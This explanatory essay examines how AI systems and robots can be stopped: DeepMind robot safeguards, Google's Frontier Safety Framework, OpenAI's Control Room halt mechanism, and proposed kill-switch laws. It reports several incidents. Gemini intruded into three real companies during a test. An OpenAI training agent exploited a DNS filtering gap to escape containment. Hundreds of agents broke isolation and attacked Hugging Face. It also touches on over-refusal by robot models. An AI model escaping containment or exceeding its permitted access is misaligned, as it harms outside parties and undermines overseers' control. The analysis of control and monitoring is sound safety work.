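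The language model's instructions include a "Robot Constitution", a set of rules, the first of which is not to injure people. Other rules forbid tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. But the DeepMind team warns that even a well-prompted model can't guarantee safety, so it added two stops that don't depend on the language model. The robots stopped automatically if the force on their joints exceeded a set limit, and a human supervisor with a physical off switch kept every active robot in sight.

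Suppose a robot is putting a cup on a shelf and presses its arm against an edge that its camera missed. When the force on its joints exceeds a set limit, the robot stops, even if the language model's output indicates that the task is going well. But a force limit works only on contact. If the robot holds a full cup of coffee over someone's laptop, the force on its joints is normal, and the supervisor has to notice the danger.

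Google DeepMind doesn't report how often either stop was used, so the trials don't show how reliable the stops were. Keeping every robot in sight also gets harder as the number of robots grows, and a robot in a private home would usually have no trained supervisor.

### When the model watches for people

In the newer Gemini Robotics systems, the AI model now does part of the supervisor's job. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a hazard must pass through every slice to cause an accident. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) explains that semantic safety covers the many common-sense rules of working around people. The report also describes automated attacks that Google DeepMind was developing to find weaknesses in its own models.

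The physical safeguards depend partly on whoever builds the robot. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* recommends connecting the model to separate, safety-critical controllers that prevent collisions and limit force. These controllers must suit the particular hardware. The company also tells people who want to try its models that it hasn't tested them on every robot, and that safe use is their own responsibility.

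In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, in which one model plans the work and another turns each step into movement. The planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, also watches for people. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model halted a humanoid robot when someone was nearby and let the robot resume only once the area was clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) says the model does this with "safety tool calls", commands that tell other software to bring the robot to a safe stop.

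Suppose a humanoid is carrying a crate when a child runs towards it. The planning model has to recognise the child in the video, determine that the child is too close, and send the stop command. The robot's software then has to stop the robot without letting it fall. The first three steps depend on the same model that plans where the crate goes, so if it misidentifies the child as furniture, it may plan a path too close to the child and also fail to send the stop command. AutoRT's force limit wasn't affected by its language model's mistakes in this way.

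Gemini Robotics 1.5 could detect people entering its working area and stop, but Google DeepMind describes this feature as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

Stopping quickly is also difficult, especially if the model runs in the cloud. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a safety test for language models that direct humanoids, gives a robot half a second to stop moving after it loses its camera. This leaves time for the round trip to a cloud model, whereas a simple monitor would act at once. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 0.7 metres in that time. The same test requires a robot to stay still when someone is within half a metre, so a person could cross that whole distance before the robot stopped.

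ER 2 also restarts the work by itself, whereas an emergency stop under the ISO standard stays in effect until someone resets it by hand. Restarting automatically is convenient when a colleague is passing, but it would be dangerous if the robot had knocked someone down and the person then crawled out of the camera's view.

Tests of how well AI models follow physical limits give mixed results. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, cites ASIMOV-2.0, a set of tests designed by Google DeepMind researchers. One part checks whether a model follows limits on a particular robot's force or reach. When the models had to consider those limits together with physics and images, every major model broke them at least 30% of the time. The older models in that test included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 follows safety instructions and detects people better than its predecessor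 and other leading models.

More recent general-purpose models also have trouble when people are nearby, though apparently often because they are too cautious. *LEASH* (2026) tested models on a real robot with two risky tasks, moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 never completed either task safely. In simulation, however, the two GPT models rarely declined such tasks. AutoRT's rules would have excluded both tasks from the start. Refusing is the safer mistake, but if a robot stops whenever anyone comes near, its owner may be tempted to disable the safeguard that stops it.

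Google DeepMind introduced another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, with Gemini Robotics 2. It measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is unsure. But *ARC* argues that good results would not certify a complete robot or determine what it may do at a particular site.

### What the Frontier Safety Framework requires

Limits are harder to state for a language model. The command to delete a folder is the same whether the user wanted the folder gone or the model misunderstood, so a monitor can't judge the command without knowing what the user intended. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's published rules for severe risks from its most capable models, instead defines limits by what a model is able to do. When a model reaches one, Google has to assess the risk and decide which safeguards to apply.

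Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework first appeared in May 2024. Its main thresholds are "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. They cover help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, manipulation, and automating AI research.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework first addressed shutdown in version 3.0, in September 2025. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, wrote that the company had expanded the framework to cover future models that might interfere with their operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down their operations". A similar worry had motivated Orseau and Armstrong's work nine years earlier. The previous version had only an exploratory approach, with warning levels for when a model starts to think deceptively. Google already required a safety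 case, a detailed argument that the risk is under control, before releasing a model that had reached a relevant critical level. Version 3.0 extended this requirement to large-scale use inside the company of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

Version 3.1, published in April 2026, doesn't repeat the phrase about shutdown, but it introduces "tracked capability levels" for risks that are significant but less than severe, including one for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level if it can learn enough about its situation, and evade basic oversight well enough, that without extra safeguards Google can't rule out the model "significantly undermining human control".

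The threshold is cautious, since a model reaches it if Google can't rule out that the model would undermine control. Google promises to periodically assess the risk from models that reach this level, including the risk from sensitive uses inside the company such as automating AI research. It requires a safety case only at the critical levels.

Google can also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. This is hard to judge because a model at this level is, by definition, good at working out its situation, so it may notice when it is being tested.

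The framework names several safeguards that Google may use against misalignment:

- **Limiting affordances:** restricting what the model has access to, such as tools, accounts and data.
- **Monitoring and escalation:** watching the model's behaviour and passing on anything that needs attention.
- **Auditing:** examining the model or its use for signs of trouble.
- **Alignment training:** training the model to behave as intended.
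- **Chain-of-thought monitoring:** checking the reasoning that the model writes out as it works. Google mentions this as an extra measure for high-risk uses inside the company.

Google also protects its models against theft and says the same security helps prevent a model from copying itself out of the company's systems.

Some of these safeguards could form part of a stop, but none is a stop by itself. Version 3.1 of the framework doesn't require Google to be able to halt a running model, and it includes no time limit for halting one and no requirement to test shutdown. Of the five parts of a stop, the framework provides something like a bound and a detector, and it has an internal governance body decide whether to release a model. It doesn't specify who could order a halt after a warning, how the order would reach the model, or what state the model should end up in. The 2018 account of the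 cooling system at least describes an automatic handover and a backup.

Google can presumably still cut off access to a model that it runs on its own computers, and it describes the framework as only one part of its safety practices. But the framework contains no commitment to stop a model quickly, so outsiders can't use it to check whether Google could.

Version 3.1 of the framework was still the latest on DeepMind's website in July 2026, and Google has promised to review the framework at least once a year. In June 2026, Google DeepMind published a plan for AI agents that includes real-time shutdown at a later stage.

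### The test that reached three real companies

In May 2026, Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real companies during a security test set by the outside evaluator Irregular. The model had been told to retrieve information from a fictional company's software. Sabin reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) that the fictional company had the same name as a real one, and that the model had internet access it wasn't supposed to have.

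According to Google, the model treated the websites as part of the test and stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company. Irregular says that in late July it notified the AI companies involved. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) also gives the end of July, but the Chinese news site 凤凰网 writes in *Gemini入侵三家公司，谷歌为何数月后才披露？* (2026) that Irregular had told Google in May. The Wall Street Journal first reported the story on 18 September, and Google confirmed it the same day.

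If the July date is right, Google didn't know about the intrusions for about two to three months. Google says they ended because Gemini recognised its mistake, which happened only after it had got in. If Gemini hadn't recognised the mistake, or had recognised it and carried on, Google might not have found out any sooner. In the cooling system, by contrast, a separate monitor ends the AI's control whether or not the AI has detected a problem.

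The boundary was also unclear. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on the procedures and safeguards for these tests, which usually allowed internet access. Each side could therefore have assumed the other was controlling what the models could reach. Irregular says it has since fixed all the known problems. Google says it worked with Irregular on the changes and made sure the three companies knew what had happened.

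Google didn't consider the episode misalignment and saw no need to disclose it publicly. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) quotes Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, as saying that the model "acted appropriately". Google called the incident a case of "mistaken identity" and compared Gemini to the ethical hackers who help companies find security flaws, though ethical hackers work with the owner's permission.

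Others favour a lower bar for disclosure. Discussing new reporting rules, Kai Chen, who leads alignment work at OpenAI, told the Wall Street Journal that a finding can be worth sharing even if it caused no harm and revealed no wider pattern. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already disclosed similar incidents linked to Irregular's tests. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that Irregular told all four companies in late July and that Google was the last to disclose.

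Gemini may have made an honest mistake, as Google says, in the sense that it didn't knowingly attack a real company, but the failure to detect the intrusions sooner matters just as much either way. The Frontier Safety Framework wouldn't have required Google to publish the incident. Under the framework, Google aims to inform governments when a model has reached a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, and it uses its own judgement for most other disclosures.

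The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) quotes Adkins as saying the events show why it is important to train powerful models to act responsibly. Training may well explain why Gemini stopped. But if the test was meant to run offline, a simple alarm on any outside connection could have alerted people in May, before the model detected its mistake.

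## What does it take to stop a model that runs on many machines?

An alarm on Gemini's outside connections would only have alerted people to a problem. Someone would still have had to stop the model, which is easy if it runs in one place. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, calls a local cut-off switch "probably technically trivial", because someone can unplug a cable. He says doing the same worldwide would be "an almost impossible thing to do".

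A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and any powerful enough computer with the file can run a copy. A company with millions of users runs many copies in several data centres. If someone unplugs one server, the copies on it stop, but the company's software sends the users' requests to other servers. To stop the whole model, the company has to cut off something that every copy needs.

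RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026) quotes Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, who says that whoever deployed an agent can stop it by cutting off its computing power. But if AI spreads a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, he says people would have to stop all the copies at the same time, "device by device by device".

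The developer also can't switch off copies of the model that other people have downloaded or stolen. It can take the weights off its website, but existing copies will still work on computers it doesn't control. Vermeer has explored the much more speculative idea of using "hunter/killer" AI agents to track down and disrupt a rogue system that nobody can reach.

Even if a company controls every copy, stopping them all cuts off customers who have done nothing wrong. Papernot expects this problem to grow as institutions and businesses build AI into their daily work. Suppose a hospital's appointment system uses the same model as an agent attacking a bank. The company could suspend only the agent's account or move the hospital to an older model, but it would have to be prepared for either. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at the Sorbonne, considers this growing dependence a more concrete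 risk than an AI that develops a will of its own.

### An order to stop or a permission to run

Most stop buttons send an order, and the machine runs until the order arrives. The alternative is to give the machine a short-lived permission and keep renewing it, so that people can stop the machine by letting the permission expire.

Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggests building this kind of keep-alive signal into every data-centre chip. Each chip would run only if it received a message from the authorities every minute.

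| | Order to stop | Permission to run |
|---|---|---|
| How people stop the machine | They send an order | They stop renewing the permission |
| What happens if the network fails | The machine keeps running | The machine stops when the last permission expires |
| What an attacker must do to keep it running | Block the order | Forge the permission |
| Main drawback | The order may not arrive | A fault may stop useful work |

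Accidental stops could be common. If one message in 10,000 went missing (an invented figure), a chip that needed one every minute would stop by accident about once a week. Engineers could let the chip run until it had missed three messages in a row. Accidental stops would then be very rare if the losses were unrelated, but a deliberate stop would take up to three minutes instead of one. A cut cable would still stop every chip in the building by blocking all the messages.

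Nitzberg's scheme could let the authorities stop some copies that the developer can't, such as downloaded weights that another company runs on chips that have the receiver. It wouldn't work on chips made without one. The scheme would also give whoever sends the messages the power to stop every data centre that relies on them, so a fault or a break-in at the sender could do enormous damage.

### How OpenAI halts its research models

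OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a similar permission system that the company has built in software, also called Control Room. This central system tracks the jobs in which OpenAI runs models for research, including training, evaluation and data processing, and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

*OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a monitoring model that examines another model's reasoning and actions. If it finds a possible problem, it either alerts people or pauses the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. When the job next asks the model for output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if Control Room has marked the job as stopped.

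An agent built on a language model needs new output to choose each new action, so this check can halt it without its cooperation. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent answers, which lets the software briefly keep using an old permission. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software rejects every request that depends on it until the service returns. A failure therefore stops the work, as it does with Nitzberg's chips. The system already covers all of OpenAI's research jobs with its most capable ("frontier") models. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that the stop works even if researchers haven't built one into their own programs.

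OpenAI has separate arrangements for withdrawing a model from its public services, so the 35-second figure doesn't apply to a shutdown of ChatGPT. Halting a model's output doesn't undo what an agent has already done. If the agent has started a program on another company's server, that program may keep running without the model.

### Detection, decision and halt

The halt is only the last part of the time that a stop takes:

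time to stop = detection + decision + halt

Under the 35-second limit in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an agent could take up to 70 more actions after someone gives the order to stop, assuming an illustrative rate of two actions a second.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave times for the two earlier stages. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity.

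| Stage | Longest time under these targets | Actions at two a second |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30 minutes | 3,600 |
| Decision | 30 minutes | 3,600 |
| Halt | 35 seconds | 70 |
| Total | 1 hour and 35 seconds | 7,270 |

An instantaneous halt would prevent 70 of these 7,270 actions, or about 1%. Issuing the alert one minute sooner would prevent 120. The detection stage could take longer than the table shows, because the 30 minutes begin only when the monitoring system notices something. But OpenAI can skip the decision stage in some cases, because a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet.

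An incident on 20 September 2026 shows why the automatic stop has to work. An agent in training, which should have been offline, found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (Thubron, 2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

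At two actions a second, the agent could have taken 1,800 actions before the alert and more than 18,000 after it. If the job had stopped 35 seconds after the alert, the total would have been under 1,900. Detection was fairly quick, and most of the delay came from the failed stop.

These figures are for a single agent. OpenAI says the size of its research projects is one reason for stricter controls, and cites 10,000 agents that worked together on a mathematical problem about fluid flow. At the same illustrative rate, that many agents could take 700,000 actions in 35 seconds.

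Detection can also take days, and a faster switch doesn't help a developer that doesn't know it needs to stop anything. In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of the hacking abilities of about 1,200 agents. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they found a way to communicate and reached the internet, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Perez notes that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Google seems to have taken months to learn of Gemini's intrusions.

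Better detection has a price, though. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the models it watches.

### Why people might not press it

Vermeer doubts that companies would use a kill switch even if they had one, because a shutdown disrupts their business and helps their competitors. Stopping a system is worthwhile if

chance that the danger is real × damage prevented > cost of stopping

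Suppose a shutdown would cost a company $10 million and prevent $1 billion of damage if the danger is real. Society gains from stopping the system if the chance of real danger is above 1%. But if the company would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, it gains from stopping only when the chance is above 10%. At 5%, the company does better to keep the system running, although a shutdown would be better for society.

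Nobody is likely to know the chance of danger that precisely. Nitzberg points out that the people in charge may have to decide before they have all the information. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, therefore wants companies to settle in advance how they will respond. Without the right policies, he says, "they have no prayer in a kill switch system".

OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a policy of this kind. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show that the alarm is false, so doubt leads to a stop, much as a missing message would stop Nitzberg's chips.

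Vermeer, Kahana and Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, disagree about how useful the idea of a kill switch is. Vermeer thinks local cut-offs could be enough for the incidents seen so far. Kahana would call a kill switch "an ecosystem of actions" that can stop a system, isolate it or safely reduce what it does. Baker calls talk of a single switch "reductive" because AI consists of so many interconnected technologies.

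Part of the disagreement is about what needs stopping. Vermeer's cable would have stopped the September agent, which was still running on OpenAI's computers. It would also have cut off the July agents, but Hugging Face would still have had to check and repair its own systems. Kahana and Baker both want better monitoring, and the times in these incidents support their view.

OpenAI's recent pauses count against the strongest version of Vermeer's claim. The company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated the DNS incident. It had already paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks over the summer. It also wrote that its stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". However, these pauses followed serious incidents and affected research, and withdrawing a product that customers pay for would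 be harder.

Someone outside the company may also claim the right to stop a model. In June, the US government issued an order to Anthropic over Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without disclosing a specific national-security finding. According to an Axios report that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

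### What the proposed US law would require

Perez examined 40 laws and other instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may run again.

In September 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC that kill switches for AI systems might have to be mandatory. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had already introduced a bill to make them mandatory, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It was still in committee in mid-September.

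The bill applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company that offers them earns at least $500 million a year from them. Its main provisions are:

- **Ability to stop:** the company must be able to stop the system from producing output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.
- **Government orders:** after a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security may order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger. The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.
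- **Grounds for an order:** these include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system that hides its actions from monitoring, a loss of control, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage.
- **After the stop:** the company must preserve the model's weights and records, tell users as far as it can, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The government then checks.
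- **Appeal:** the company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and 60 days to go to court. Asking for reconsideration does not suspend the order.
- **Penalties:** up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, and up to $2 million a day for other violations.

This would settle much of what was unclear in June, including who may give an order, on what grounds and how a company can challenge it. The large fines would also make it more expensive for a company to delay.

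In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu, one of the sponsors, argues that the bill is urgent because advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, are already hacking other companies. A developer's switch also works best on these models.

The main worry about a government-ordered shutdown, which TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises, is its effect on businesses that rely on the model. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the officials who write the detailed rules to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. They must also consider milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving its users to a backup or an earlier version.

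The bill does less about copies outside the developer's control. It covers companies that provide access through a hosted service or something similar, so it might not cover a developer that only publishes its weights. Officials would have to consider how developers release their weights when they update these definitions each year.

The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", although the attack on Hugging Face began in a test. It defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so officials could argue that the exclusion no longer applies once agents escape. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", so the scope of that exclusion could be disputed.

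The bill also sets no maximum time for a halt. A company has up to 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, and the federal government must consult and decide before it can give an order. That order could overrule a company that refuses to act, but it would usually come too late to stop an agent that does its damage in minutes. Against such an agent, the bill's requirement that each company maintain the ability to stop its models matters more than the government's power to order a stop.

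### Britain's debate about data centres

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament. As worded in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, it would let the government take "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems they use, in an AI emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the intended cases as catastrophic risks to people's lives, essential services or national security.

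In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers and called them a "vital safety net". Unlike a switch at the developer, these powers could stop a downloaded model running in a British data centre even if the developer was abroad or no longer existed. Perez also recommends emergency powers over AI infrastructure, and a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where a stop is possible.

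But closing a data centre also stops everything else in it, and a British order can't close one in another country. Critics quoted in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* support the effort to protect national security but also want British companies to rely less on foreign technology.

Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the UK government rejected the calls for a kill switch in September 2026. The full headline refers to superintelligent systems created in the US, and systems created abroad are the obvious difficulty with any national switch. The government also declined to support Sobel's separate bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, but left open the possibility of narrower measures against national-security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban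 on superintelligent AI*.

### Promises to halt development

Google's public promise about halting concerns development. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits set in advance. The companies set their own limits, and OpenAI, which also signed, describes the commitments as voluntary (OpenAI, 2025).

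A company could keep this promise and still take hours to stop a model that is already running. Having an excellent switch also does not ensure that a company will stop developing models it should abandon. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the development of the most capable models, and the head of Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day. Amodei suggested placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating checks on what new models can do. As Perez points out, these measures do not specify who may stop a system already in operation, or how.
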